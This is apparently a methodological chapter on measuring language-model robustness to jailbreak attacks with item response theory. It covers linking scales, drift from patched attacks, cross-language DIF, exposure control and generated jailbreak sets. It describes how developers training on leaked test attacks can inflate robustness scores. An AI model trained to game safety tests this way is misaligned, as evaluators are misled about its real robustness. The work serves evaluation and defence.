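| Direct harmful requests | HarmBench, AdvBench, SORRY-Bench, Do-Not-Answer, SimpleSafetyTests |
| Harmful requests with adversarial or disguised wording | AIR-Bench 2024, Anthropic Red Team, Adversarial Humanities Benchmark |
| Requests that test for excessive refusal or depend on context | OR-Bench-Hard, Health-ORSC |
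| Knowledge, truthfulness or safety questions | SafetyBench, WMDP, TruthfulQA |

The first two groups overlap. Spagliardi and colleagues describe Anthropic Red Team as adversarial dialogues written by people, but elsewhere they list it among tests of direct harmful requests. The Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, used by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, puts harmful requests into literary and other unusual styles, which is a mild form of jailbreak.

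As the studies describe them, none of these benchmarks contains attacks that a program has optimized to break a model, or attacks that adapt to the model's answers. The item values and savings therefore apply mainly to fixed requests that people wrote. Adaptive selection helped on AIR-Bench and Anthropic Red Team, which have adversarial wording, and also on SimpleSafetyTests, which doesn't. These results give little indication of how well adaptive selection would work on a bank of optimized jailbreaks.

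## Putting different models and attack sets on one scale

Safety testers often have to replace their attacks, because developers train new models to resist the old ones. Suppose a laboratory calibrates one set of attacks in spring on one group of models, and another set in autumn on a newer group. It now has two θ scales, and a model with θ = 1 on the spring scale may be more or less robust than one with θ = 1 on the autumn scale. To place both sets on one scale, which is called linking, the laboratory needs some attacks or models that appear in both calibrations.

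### Why the two scales differ

Each scale takes its zero and its unit from its own reference group. If the autumn models are more robust and more varied than the spring ones, the autumn scale has a higher zero and a larger unit.

If the same IRT model holds in both groups, converting between the scales takes only two numbers. *Evaluating Different Equating Setups in the Continuous Item Pool Calibration* gives the formulas for the two-parameter model, which here become

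θ_old = A·θ_new + B, b_old = A·b_new + B, and a_old = a_new/A.

The slope A converts the unit and the intercept B moves the origin. Two calibrations with no models or attacks in common can't determine either number. If the autumn models pass more often, they may be more robust or the autumn attacks may be easier, and both explanations fit the data equally well.

### Linking through shared attacks

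Suppose the two sets have ten attacks in common. On the old scale, these ten have a mean difficulty of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.0. On the new scale, the same ten have a mean of 0.0 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The mean-sigma method picks the A and B that make the two means and the two standard deviations agree:

A = 1.0/0.8 = 1.25 and B = 0.5 − 1.25 × 0.0 = 0.5.

A model with θ = 1.0 on the new scale therefore has θ = 1.25 × 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.75 on the old one. Its standard error is also multiplied by 1.25, so 0.3 becomes 0.375. The average autumn model is at 0 on the new scale and 0.5 on the old one, so the autumn group is on average half a unit more robust than the spring group.

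Rescaling changes an autumn attack's difficulty from b = 0.2 to b = 0.75 and its discrimination from a = 1.5 to a = 1.2, but the model's chance of resisting it stays at 77%.

The mean-sigma method uses only difficulties, so a single attack with a nearly flat curve and a badly estimated difficulty can distort it. Characteristic-curve methods avoid much of this problem by choosing A and B so that the fitted curves match as closely as possible. *Towards standardized patient reported physical function outcome reporting*, a study of health questionnaires, used one of these methods to link a separate calibration to a joint one, and the differences between the two almost disappeared.

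The link has its own error, which every converted score shares. If each shared attack's difficulty has a standard error of 0.16 in both calibrations, the converted average is uncertain by about 0.08. Sending more prompts to each model doesn't reduce this error. The error shifts all the autumn models together relative to the spring ones, so it doesn't affect comparisons between two autumn models.

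### An attack that developers have patched

Shared attacks can link two scales only if their difficulty hasn't changed relative to the others. Suppose one of the ten was hard, with a difficulty of 1.0 on the new scale (1.75 on the old). Before the autumn calibration, developers trained their models to resist it, and its estimated difficulty on the new scale fell to −1.0. The other nine attacks were unaffected.

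The ten new difficulties now have a mean of −0.2 and a standard deviation of about 0.77. The mean-sigma method gives A = 1.29 and B = 0.76, with these results.

| θ on the new scale | Correct θ on the old scale | θ with the patched attack in the link |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.75 | −0.53 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1.75 | 2.05 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 3.34 |

All the autumn models look 0.2 to 0.3 units more robust than they are. The method assumes the patched attack is as hard as before, so it attributes the extra passes to a general improvement in the models. A developer could fix a single attack and report that robustness had improved across the board.

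Psychometricians call such a change item parameter drift. According to *Investigating the Impact of Item Parameter Drift for Item Response Theory Models*, one possible cause in schools is a curriculum change, which is much like training a model on a known attack.

A tester can look for drift by converting each shared attack's new difficulty to the old scale and comparing it with the old value. Here the patched attack is off by 2.3 units and the others by about 0.3 or less. Removing the patched attack and recalculating restores A = 1.25 and B = 0.5. *Test Equating of the Medical Licensing Examination in 2003 and 2004* used a simpler version of this check, keeping a shared question only if its difficulty differed by less than 1 between the two years, which left 30 questions.

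This check works only if most of the shared attacks are unchanged. If developers have patched eight of the ten, the two unpatched attacks will look like the ones that drifted.

### Linking through shared models

The tester can instead give some models both attack sets. The calculation then uses the means and standard deviations of those models' θ values instead of the attacks' difficulties. *Paper- vs. computer-based assessment in high-stakes testing* describes this method applied to people who take two versions of an examination.

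In ATLAS, the adaptive testing system described earlier, Li and colleagues used shared language models to link parts of the same benchmark. Fitting a three-parameter IRT model to a whole benchmark would have taken too much computation, so they divided each benchmark into 6 to 50 subsets of at least 100 items and calibrated each subset separately. Every language model had answered every item, so they could link the subsets using the entire reference group of several thousand models.

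Li and colleagues point out that people can rarely take every subset, because they get tired and improve with practice. Linking is unusually easy when the same models take every subset, because setting the models' average ability to 0 and its standard deviation to 1 puts the subsets on nearly the same scale from the start.

Linking attack sets from different years is harder, because someone has to run the older models on the new attacks. Open-weight models are the best choice for this, since a tester can keep the exact files, while a company may alter or withdraw a model it hosts.

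Shared models solve the problem of patched attacks, because later training doesn't change an old model's weights. But the mean-sigma method can match the means and standard deviations of any two sets of scores, even if the sets measure different things. Suppose twenty models take a set of fictional framings and a set of encoded requests, and their θ values on the two sets correlate at only 0.2. The method still produces an A and a B, but a converted score is a poor predictor of how a model would do on the other set. The tester should therefore check the correlation before using the link. In the examination study, the researchers also flagged people whose two scores differed unusually widely, and reported the link with and without them.

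### Calibrating everything together

In joint calibration, the tester puts both attack sets into one response matrix, leaves blanks where a model never faced an attack, and estimates all model and attack parameters together. This puts the estimates on one scale without the separate linking constants A and B. The two sets still need some shared attacks or models, or the matrix splits into two unconnected blocks.

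Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated this kind of incomplete matrix. In one example, eight security products face six types of attack, with a third of the combinations missing. A weak product faces only easy attacks, and the strongest faces mostly hard ones. Ranking the products by average success gave a correlation of 0.81 with the true order, while a jointly fitted two-parameter model recovered the order perfectly. In another simulation, where every system faced every item, both methods ranked the systems correctly. These results show how much linking can help under ideal conditions, because Kang fitted the same kind of model that generated the data, with 500 trials for each combination. Real attacks can also drift or measure a second trait.

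Joint calibration creates a new scale each time, so adding next year's models changes the published scores of this year's. *Establishing a common metric for patient-reported outcomes in cancer patients* describes how researchers return to an established scale by calculating linking constants after joint calibration. Researchers can also fix the old items at their old values and estimate only the new ones. This keeps past scores unchanged, but a patched attack among the fixed items biases the estimates for the new ones.

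### Differential item functioning

An attack has differential item functioning (DIF) when its difficulty relative to the other attacks differs between groups of models. A patched attack is one example, and judge errors can also cause DIF. A difference in pass rates isn't enough to show DIF, because newer models that resist every attack more often may simply be more robust.

A simple way to detect differential item functioning is to match models from two groups by total score and compare their results on one attack. Suppose that, among models with similar totals, 60% of group A and 30% of group B resist the attack. The odds of resisting are 1.5 and 0.43, so the odds ratio is 3.5. If the attack's discrimination a is 1, this corresponds to a difference in difficulty of ln 3.5, or about 1.25. The Mantel–Haenszel test combines these comparisons across all levels of the total score.

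An attack's curve can also be steeper for group A than for group B, so that the attack is harder for group A among weak models and harder for group B among strong ones. The Mantel–Haenszel test can miss this because the differences partly cancel. Logistic regression can detect it by predicting a pass from the total score, the group, and the product of score and group. Lord's χ² test instead measures how far an item's fitted IRT parameters, a and b, differ between groups relative to their estimation errors.

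All of these methods need something to match on. If the total score includes many items with DIF, the matching is wrong and good items can look biased. Testers therefore look for anchor items, which behave the same way in every group, and use them to set the scale. But they need a scale to find the anchors, so they start with an approximate one and refine it.

### The same prompts in ten languages

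Zhang and colleagues, whose evidence for a single safety trait came up earlier, used anchors to compare 61 model configurations across ten languages. They extended the two-parameter model to

P(pass) = 1/(1 + exp(−a[(θ + δ) − (b + γ + τ)])).

Here θ is the configuration's robustness and b is the prompt's difficulty, both in English. The term δ is how much the configuration's robustness changes in the other language, and γ is how much harder that language makes every prompt. The term τ, which measures DIF, is the extra difficulty of one prompt in one language. In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero.

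Suppose a configuration with θ = 1 is tested on a prompt with a = 2 and b = 0. In English, it passes 88% of the time. If δ = −0.2, γ = 0.3 and τ = 0.5 in Swahili, the difference between robustness and difficulty falls from 1 to 0, and the pass rate falls to 50%.

The data alone can't separate γ from τ, because adding 1 to a language's γ and subtracting 1 from τ for every prompt in that language changes no prediction. Anchor prompts, whose τ is kept close to zero, prevent this. To choose them, Zhang and colleagues dropped prompts with pass rates below 5% or above 95%, calculated Lord's χ² between English and each other language, and kept the 40 prompts with the lowest average χ². For the remaining prompts, they used a prior that pulls most τ values toward zero but allows a few large ones.

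The anchors don't separate γ from δ, because adding the same amount to a language's γ and to every configuration's δ for that language leaves the predictions unchanged. Only the priors distinguish a hard language from one in which all the models are weak.

Zhang and colleagues tested anchor selection on simulated data. When half the prompts had DIF, split evenly between harder and easier than expected, only 4% of the chosen anchors had DIF. When all the DIF prompts were harder, 60% of the chosen anchors had DIF, which is worse than the 50% expected from choosing at random. With only a quarter of the prompts affected, the method still worked fairly well, and 8% of the anchors had DIF. These results matter for linking attack sets over time, because developers' patches all change difficulty in the same direction.

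Earlier research had suggested that models are least safe in languages with little training data, such as Swahili and Javanese. GPT models often followed this pattern, but 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Most models appear at several sampling settings, so the 22 configurations represent only six of the 16 base models. Refitting with each of the other nine languages as the reference gave counts between 19 and 22, so the result depends little on using English. Grok's safe responses in other languages also weren't just failures to understand. When Zhang and colleagues corrected for incomprehension in four languages, including English, Grok's failure rates changed by less than one percentage point.

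Poor translation explains little of the DIF overall. Automated measures of translation quality correlated with τ at about −0.10, which accounts for roughly 1% of its variation. But bad translations caused some of the most extreme cases. For example, a question about how to hot-wire a car was translated into Bengali as how to warm it up. Among 30 well-translated prompts with extreme τ values, native speakers found a possible cultural explanation for 12, such as a reference to the FBI or US Social Security numbers.

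Zhang and colleagues also tested how well the model could predict responses in a language it had no data on. It reached an AUC of 0.875 (0.5 is chance). The τ terms didn't contribute, because estimating a prompt's τ in a language requires data from that language. Baselines that used language-specific rates scored 0.5, and one that used each configuration's overall pass rate scored 0.701. The comparison didn't include each prompt's average pass rate in the other nine languages, which would have been a more demanding baseline.

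Predicting results for a new family of models was harder. When the researchers held out a whole family, the IRT model reached 0.834, while looking up how often other families passed the same prompt in the same language reached 0.863. The IRT model loses its main advantage here because the tester can't estimate θ for a new family without any of its answers.

Item discriminations (*a*) may carry over between languages less well than difficulties. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) calibrated translated mathematics and general knowledge questions separately in each language, using about 100 models. For the mathematics questions, the correlation between two languages averaged about 0.5 for difficulty but only about 0.1 for discrimination. They report that calibrations on separate halves of the models agreed strongly within each language,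 so estimation error is probably not the main reason. If attacks behave similarly, an adaptive test that uses an English calibration to pick highly discriminating items could be quite inefficient in Thai.

### Model families and types of attack

Items can also show DIF between models from different developers, because each developer trains against a different collection of attacks. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) studied five model families, including Qwen and Llama, on five benchmarks of ordinary ability. After allowing for differences in several abilities, they kept the half of the items that least favored particular families and reweighted them to preserve the mix of subjects and difficulty. They chose these items using models from some publishers and scored models from others.

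The overall rankings barely changed, with Kendall's τ between 0.90 and 0.95, but many close comparisons did. On four of the benchmarks, 31% to 47% of the model pairs from different families that had been within one percentage point of each other switched order. Random subsets of the same size and mix typically reversed 11% to 25% of these pairs. On the fifth benchmark, each method reversed about a third. No family benefited consistently, so the result is a reason to distrust small gaps in general, not a particular developer.

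A robustness score should include items whose DIF reflects a real difference between models. If one developer has trained its models to resist fictional framings, they are harder to attack that way, and the score should reflect it. These items are unsuitable as anchors, however, because linking on them would count this specific strength as general robustness. If DIF comes from a judge making more errors on one family's responses, the tester should correct it.

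The model used for languages could also work for types of attack. A tester would present the same harmful goals as plain requests, fictional scenes and encoded text, with plain requests as the reference. Then γ would be how much harder an encoding makes all the goals, τ how much harder it makes one particular goal, and δ how robust a particular model is to encodings. Wide variation in δ between models would be evidence that robustness to encodings is a separate trait, which a single linked θ would hide.

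### θ or an expected pass rate

Even when scales are linked perfectly, testers disagree about which number to compare. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that average accuracy and θ rest on different theories of capability. An average treats every item as equally informative, while IRT gives some items more weight than others. They want evaluators to state which theory they are using and why, but don't consider either one better in general.

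Suppose two models face the same 100 attacks, all with b = 0. Fifty have steep response curves (a = 2) and fifty have flatter ones (a = 0.5). The θ values below are maximum-likelihood estimates.

| | Steep attacks resisted | Flat attacks resisted | Pass rate | θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 60% | 0.57 |
| Model B | 20 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 60% | −0.05 |

Someone who prefers θ would rank A higher, because resisting the steep attacks is better evidence of the trait the test measures. Results on the flat attacks depend mostly on other things, so a good estimate should give them less weight. Another reason to prefer θ is that it can be compared across different sets of attacks.

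One argument for pass rates is that a successful flat attack does as much harm as a successful steep one. Discrimination measures how well an attack separates the models in a reference group, not how common or dangerous the attack is. If real attackers used these 100 attacks equally often, models A and B would fail equally often, and ranking A higher would mislead a customer choosing between them.

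The results in this example also look statistically suspect. If a single trait explained them, the expected pass rate on a fixed set of attacks would rise steadily with θ, so two models with equal pass rates on a long test would have nearly equal θ. At θ = −0.05, model B should resist about 25 of the flat attacks, but it resisted 40. A gap that large suggests that the flat attacks measure a second trait. When θ and the pass rate on the same long test disagree strongly, the tester should question the IRT model before ranking the language models.

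*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3), keeps accuracy as the main quantity but distinguishes two versions. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is performance on all the questions that could have been in the set. Suppose a model always resists 80 particular attacks out of 100 and always fails against the other 20. Its pass rate on that set is exactly 80% in every run. As an estimate for similar attacks in general, the 80% has a standard error of 4 percentage points if the 100 attacks are treated as a random sample.

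Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with generalized linear mixed models, a family that includes the one-parameter IRT model. They tested 22 language models on three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, says the estimates are similar to simple averages and have narrower confidence intervals, but the method requires more assumptions. The method also estimates latent ability and question difficulty, which evaluators can use to explain the accuracy figures.

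A tester can combine the two approaches by linking with θ and then reporting an expected pass rate on a stated set of attacks. Suppose the set has three equally common attacks with a = 1 and difficulties of 0, 1 and 2 on the old scale. The model from the linking example, at θ = 1.75, would resist them with probabilities of 85%, 68% and 44%, so its expected pass rate is 66%. If the patched attack distorted the link, the model's θ would be 2.05 and its expected pass rate 71%. The expected pass rate is accurate only if both the link and the fitted curves are right, but readers can see which attacks it refers to and give more weight to the ones they expect to face.

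The results from Zhang and colleagues show why a score needs this kind of description. They tested all 61 configurations on the same prompts, yet 43% moved ten or more places when ranked by θ instead of pooled failure rate. Within any one language, the two rankings agreed much more closely. One likely reason for the overall disagreement is that θ in their model is robustness in English, while the pooled rate is an average over ten languages.

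## Overused items, training on the test and suspicious answers

An attack's calibrated difficulty no longer holds once developers train their models to resist it. Adaptive testing can make this happen sooner, because a program that always picks the most informative item sends the same few attacks to nearly every model and leaves much of the item bank unused.

### Why a few items appear in most tests

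An item's exposure rate is the share of test-takers who receive it. The average rate across the bank is the test length divided by the number of items in the bank. If every test has 20 items from a bank of 400, the average is 5% under any selection rule. The rule affects only how evenly exposure is spread across the items.

Choosing items by maximum information uses some items far more often than others. If every test starts at θ = 0, every model gets the same first item. The second item depends only on whether the model passed the first, so at most two items can appear second, at most four can appear third, and so on. The first five places in the test therefore never involve more than 31 items, however large the bank is. Steep items are also the most informative choice over a wide range of θ, and a flat item may never be the best choice for any model.

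Han (2018), in *Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing*, simulated 2,000 people who each took 20 items from a bank of 400. When the program selected items only by maximum information, it never used more than half of the bank and used the most discriminating items far too often. In a simulation in *A multidimensional Elo method for online item calibration*, random selection left no items underused, while adaptive selection left between 12% and 16% underused in tests where each item measured one trait.

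### Kaplan and the GRE

The testing organization ETS learned about this problem in 1994. It had recently introduced a computerized adaptive version of the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a graduate admissions test, and offered it almost every day. According to *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (Los Angeles Times, 1994), the test-preparation company Kaplan sent 20 employees to take the test once each and remember what they could. Nobody told them which questions to concentrate on. Kaplan said that together they had collected 70% to 80% of the questions.

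ETS halted the computerized test for the last week of December and promised to give each question to a smaller proportion of students. It also sued Kaplan for copying its questions. In *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions*, Viadero (1998) puts the number of test-takers at 22 and reports that Kaplan agreed to pay $150,000 and not to do it again. But the judge also found that some questions had come up often enough to make cheating possible.

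ETS had expected adaptive selection to protect the test by showing different questions to students of different ability, but people of similar ability still see similar questions. *ETS and Test Cheating*, by FairTest, a group that campaigns against the misuse of standardized tests, says that the president of ETS was worried by how much the Kaplan employees' tests overlapped. FairTest's *GMAT Cheating Scandal Illustrates Computerized Testing Vulnerability* says that two ETS researchers had warned, before the adaptive GRE began in 1993, that a group might memorize different parts of the question bank and combine them.

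Uneven exposure makes such a group much more effective. If an item has exposure rate r, the chance that at least one of n people sees it is

1 − (1 − r)^n.

Suppose a 20-item test draws 15 items from a popular group of 50 in a 400-item bank and five from the other 350. The popular items then have an exposure rate of 30%, and the others about 1.4%. Twenty test takers with perfect memories would between them see nearly all of the popular items and a quarter of the others, about 137 items in total. A friend who studied their list would know about a third of the bank but, on average, about 81% of the items on the next test.

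The Daily Pennsylvanian's *ETS postpones changes to GRE format until 1999* (1995) reports that ETS responded with plans for more item pools and hundreds of additional questions. Elon University records another proposal from the time, which was to use a bank of 10,000 items, including thousands that were already public, because no student could memorize that many.

### How attack prompts reach developers

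A language model's weights don't change during a test, so the model retains nothing from it afterward. But a company that hosts its own model receives every prompt a tester sends and, depending on the terms of service, may log the prompts and train on them later. Testers can avoid this only by running the model on their own computers. Testers also publish attacks in papers and public benchmarks, and copies spread to websites that developers collect as training data.

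A public bank of 10,000 items would not protect against training on the test, because training on 10,000 prompts is easy. Adaptive selection also tends to give the most robust models the same hard attacks, since banks usually contain few of them. The developers of those models are the most able to patch the weaknesses they see, so the attacks that are hardest to replace may be the first to stop being useful as test items.

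A patched attack counts as a hard item that the model passed, which raises the estimate of θ. Suppose a model with θ = 0 takes 20 attacks with a = 1.5 and b = 0, of which it should resist about ten. If its developer has patched five of them, it resists those five and half of the other 15, or 12.5 on average. A tester using the old difficulties would estimate θ at 0.34. The error is larger if the patched attacks are steeper than the rest, which is likely because adaptive tests overuse steep attacks.

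*LeakScale* (2026) distinguishes between a model having seen a test item and gaining from it, since an example can appear in the training data without affecting the model's answers. The tester therefore needs to know whether a leaked item has become easier.

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, studied contamination in four benchmarks of ordinary ability. They treated a leaked question as differential item functioning (DIF), because it is easier for the models that memorized it. They compared models' answers to each original question with their answers to a paraphrase. A model that has the skill should do about equally well on both, while one that has memorized the question should do better on the original.

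The first check of the method used models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions. These models scored 18.7 percentage points higher on the original wording than on paraphrases, after a correction for paraphrases that were harder. Models trained only on the legitimate training questions showed no such advantage. The method missed models trained on the paraphrases, but comparing their scores on the paraphrases and on newly written questions revealed them.

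The rankings of 47 public models on original and paraphrased questions correlated at 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Xiao and Cheng conclude that leaks mostly raise every model's score about equally. But a model deliberately trained on one benchmark's questions fell 17 places when they scored it on the paraphrases.

This is reassuring for leaderboards of ordinary ability, but probably less so for tests that use attacks. Developers train their models against known jailbreaks, and each developer has its own collection, but they don't usually set out to make models memorize science questions. Even a leak that helped every model equally would spoil comparisons with last year's scores. Repeating the study with attacks would be harder, because rewording a jailbreak may change how well it works.

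### Random choice among the best items

The simplest way to spread use across more items is to pick each one at random from the few most informative. Psychometricians call this the randomesque method. ATLAS, the adaptive system described earlier, picks from the five most informative items.

The method lengthens the test only slightly if the best items are nearly equally informative. For example, if the top five have information of 0.56, 0.53, 0.50, 0.47 and 0.44, their average is 0.50, so the test would need at most about 12% more items than if it always used the best one. However, the method sets no limit on exposure, and in Han's simulations it lowered the highest exposure rates only slightly.

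Li and colleagues report that average item exposure in ATLAS stayed below 12% on its five main benchmarks, and that two models' tests shared between 11% and 24% of their items. They take this as evidence that ATLAS uses its item banks broadly, but the HellaSwag figures suggest otherwise. An average test of 41 items from a bank of 5,600 implies an average exposure of 0.7%, but the reported average is 3.9%. The higher figure makes sense if it excludes items that no model received, in which case ATLAS used only about 1,060 of the 5,600 items. The overlap between HellaSwag tests was 11%, about 15 times what even use of the bank would produce.

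An average exposure rate also hides how often the most exposed items are used. ATLAS always starts with the item whose difficulty is closest to 0 and chooses randomly only from the second item on, so every model gets the same first item.

A selection rule can't help much if the question bank is small. Li and colleagues also ran ATLAS on single subjects from MMLU. College chemistry had 77 usable questions, and ATLAS needed all of them to reach the strictest precision target for every model.

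### Sympson–Hetter and a ceiling on exposure

The Sympson–Hetter method sets a ceiling. It distinguishes between selecting an item, because it is the most informative one available, and administering it, which means actually sending it to the test-taker. The two are related by

P(administered) = P(selected) × P(administered | selected).

If the program selects an attack for 80% of models and the tester wants no more than 25% to receive it, the last term must be 0.25/0.80, or 0.3125. Each time the program selects the attack, it draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.3125, it sends the attack. Otherwise, it moves on to the next-best item and draws again.

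Of 1,000 models, the program selects this attack for 800 and sends it to 250, so the other 550 need a different one. If attack B is the next best for these 550 and was already the best for the remaining 200, the program now selects B 750 times and must send it with a probability of 0.25/0.75, or one third. That leaves 500 models for attack C, which needs a probability of one half, and the last 250 get attack D. Because restricting one item changes the figures for three others here, testers find the probabilities by simulating the whole test repeatedly until the values settle. Han notes that they must repeat the simulations whenever even one item in the bank changes.

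The ceiling also sets a minimum bank size, equal to the test length divided by the ceiling. A 30-item test needs a bank of at least 120 items with a 25% ceiling, or 3,000 with a 1% ceiling. The same limit applies within each category. If every test must include two weapons items and the bank has only three, their average exposure will be 67% no matter how the tester chooses among them.

In practice, items can exceed the ceiling. *S2A3* (2026) simulated 100,000 sessions of a high-stakes test for people with a target ceiling of 1%, and the most exposed items reached 1.09% to 1.24%. The method also does little to increase the use of items that the program rarely selects, according to *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2024).

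For language models, a ceiling on the share of test-takers who receive each attack may be the wrong limit, because one developer can submit many models and needs only one logged copy of an attack to train on it. If a developer submits ten models over a year and each has an independent 25% chance of receiving a given attack, the chance that at least one receives it is 1 − 0.75^10, or 94%. A tester would do better to limit the number of developers who receive each attack.

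Han describes the fade-away method, which could be adapted for this purpose. It keeps a running count of how often each item has been used and reduces the item's information in proportion, so that heavily used items gradually drop out of selection. It needs no simulations in advance. A safety tester evaluating a few dozen models a year could easily keep such a count for each developer.

### Saving the steep items

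Stratification by discrimination, or a-stratification, saves the steepest items until the estimate of θ is more precise. It divides the bank into layers from flattest to steepest. In Han's example, a nine-item test draws on a bank of 90 items, with 30 in each layer. The program takes the first three items from the flattest layer, the next three from the middle one and the last three from the steepest, each time choosing the item whose difficulty is closest to the current estimate of θ.

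Steep items are often hard, so the steepest layer may have too few easy items for weak models. A modified version of stratification first groups the items by difficulty and then divides each group by discrimination, so that every layer covers the full range of difficulty. Stratification works best when the test length is fixed, because the program must determine when to move to the next layer.

Lim and Han combined stratification with random choice in simulated medical examinations, using the shadow tests described earlier to balance the content. Choosing items by information alone left 35.6% of the bank unused, and stratification lowered this to 20.3%. The best of their new methods built two separate shadow tests with no unused items in common, and left only 5.0% unused. However, it lengthened the test by about a quarter, as mentioned earlier.

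| Method | Effect on exposure | Cost | Tried on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among the best few | Spreads use a little, with no ceiling | Small | Language models and people |
| Sympson–Hetter | Keeps each item close to a ceiling | Some loss of precision, and new simulations after every change | People |
| Separate ceilings for each range of θ | Also protects items among test-takers of similar ability | Much larger errors for very high and very low θ | People |
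| Stratification by discrimination | Brings flat items into use | Longer tests | People |

Most of the evidence from human testing comes from simulated test-takers. Researchers don't yet seem to have tried the last three methods on language models. The third row matters most for robustness, because similar models see similar items and an overall ceiling doesn't prevent that. In Han's simulations, separate ceilings made the standard error rise sharply above θ = 1.5 and below θ = −1.5, where the bank had few suitable items. A safety tester would face the same problem with the most robust models.

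### Private banks, monitoring and retirement

Exposure control slows a leak but doesn't stop it. A tester can also keep the bank private, as the researchers did with the medical questions described earlier. This keeps the attacks out of papers and web pages, but a company that hosts its own model will still have them in its logs. The tester needs the company to agree not to keep the prompts or train on them, and has to trust it to honor that agreement.

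If test items are kept private, outsiders can't check them. Chouldechova and colleagues read supposedly harmful requests and found that many were innocuous, which they couldn't have done with a secret list. Publishing attacks after retiring them from the test would allow some checking, although late.

Even a private bank needs monitoring, since developers may discover the weaknesses it tests on their own. One check is to estimate each new model's θ from the other items, then compare the predicted results for an attack with the actual ones. If 20 new models each have a 40% chance of resisting an attack at its old difficulty, the probability that 15 or more resist it is less than 0.2%. If 15 do, the attack has almost certainly become easier to resist.

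Smaller changes are harder to detect. If an attack with a = 1 becomes one unit easier to resist, a well-matched model's chance of resisting it rises from 50% to 73%. A tester would need about 35 such models for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance threshold. At that threshold, about 25 attacks in an unchanged bank of 500 would also look suspicious by chance. Pooling attacks that use the same method should help, because a developer who trains against one fictional framing probably weakens the others too.

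Rerunning a few old open-weight models with unchanged files is also useful. If their results on an attack shift, the likely cause is the judge or the settings.

When an attack has become easier, the tester can recalibrate it or retire it. Recalibration works if the attack is now easier for all new models by about the same amount. If only one developer has patched it, no single difficulty value fits all the models, so retirement is safer. Retiring an attack leaves the other attacks' values unchanged, unless it was a shared item in a link and distorted the scale. However, a tester who uses Sympson–Hetter has to recompute the exposure-control probabilities.

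### Replacing old attacks with generated ones

An item bank eventually runs out if removed items aren't replaced. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) automated the replacement in *Jailbreak Distillation*. They started with 200 harmful goals from HarmBench and ran existing attack programs against four small open-weight models to produce a large pool of candidate prompts. They kept the 500 prompts that worked on the most models. A tester can renew the set by running the process again, with newer attacks or models if available.

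The selected single-turn prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time on ten other models, compared with 53.1% for prompts picked at random from the pool. But the random prompts were better at telling models apart, separating 87% of model pairs with confidence against 71% for the selected ones, because prompts that succeed on nearly every model are little help in determining which is more robust. A tester who wants informative items should therefore not select for success alone.

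The researchers also built a new set that reused none of the original prompts. Its ranking of the ten models had a Kendall's τ of 0.822 with the original ranking, so four of the 45 pairs of models changed order. That is good agreement for new prompts, but not enough to settle comparisons between models that perform similarly.

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues report success rates, not IRT difficulties, and four models are far too few to calibrate any items. Before adding the new prompts to a bank, a tester would have to put them on the same scale as the old items by collecting answers from a larger reference group, including some models that took the old items. Testing 500 prompts on 100 models would produce 50,000 responses to judge. The tester could spread out this work by adding a few unscored new attacks to each regular test, although developers would then see the attacks before they count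 toward a score.

New prompts may also be too similar to the old ones. If the process that generates them uses the same goals and attack methods each time, a developer who has trained a model against the old set may already have fixed most of the weaknesses that the next set tests. The model is then really more robust to those methods, and the tester needs different methods to learn more.

*Raising the Bar* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, 2024) used an earlier system called GETA, which combines item generation with adaptive testing, to test language models for social bias, ethical judgment and toxic language. A language model trained to write test items generates new ones at the difficulty that best matches the current θ of the model being tested. An item may not have the requested difficulty, so every model in the study answers it, and the system re-estimates its difficulty from their answers.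 Only items close to the requested difficulty count toward θ. The system uses items that miss by a wide margin to train the item writer further.

GETA avoids reusing items and builds recalibration into the test. But it loses much of the efficiency of adaptive testing, because an item written for one model must also be given to all the others. The new difficulty estimates also depend on the tested models' answers, so they are imprecise when only a few models are tested.

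### Measuring how unlikely a set of answers is

A tester can also look for suspicious patterns in a single model's answers. If a model resists several hard attacks but fails against easy ones, its θ may look normal even though the pattern is improbable. Person fit measures how probable the pattern is, given the estimated θ. Educational testers use it to look for cheating and careless answers.

The most common statistic, l_z, starts with the logarithm of the probability of the observed answers:

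l = Σ [xⱼ ln Pⱼ + (1 − xⱼ) ln(1 − Pⱼ)].

The symbols are the same as before, with Pⱼ calculated at the estimated θ. On its own, l is hard to interpret because it depends on the length and difficulty of the test. The statistic therefore subtracts the expected value and divides by the standard deviation:

l_z = (l − E(l))/√Var(l), where

E(l) = Σ [Pⱼ ln Pⱼ + (1 − Pⱼ) ln(1 − Pⱼ)] and

Var(l) = Σ Pⱼ(1 − Pⱼ)[ln(Pⱼ/(1 − Pⱼ))]².

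A strongly negative l_z means the answers fit the estimated θ badly. Suppose a model has chances of 90%, 80%, 70%, 30%, 20% and 10% of resisting six equally steep attacks. The expected value of l is −2.87 and its standard deviation is 1.34.

| Attacks resisted | l | l_z |
|---|---|---|
| The three easiest | −1.37 | 1.12 |
| The second, third and hardest | −5.76 | −2.16 |
| The three hardest | −10.23 | −5.51 |

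All three patterns have three passes and give the same θ, so only the person-fit statistic distinguishes them.

*Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026) cites a 2001 result by Snijders that l_z does not follow a standard normal distribution for ordinary test-takers when θ is an estimate. Testers once assumed that it did, which would put 10% of ordinary test-takers below −1.28. It is safer to calculate l_z for a large group of ordinary models and set the cutoff from their values.

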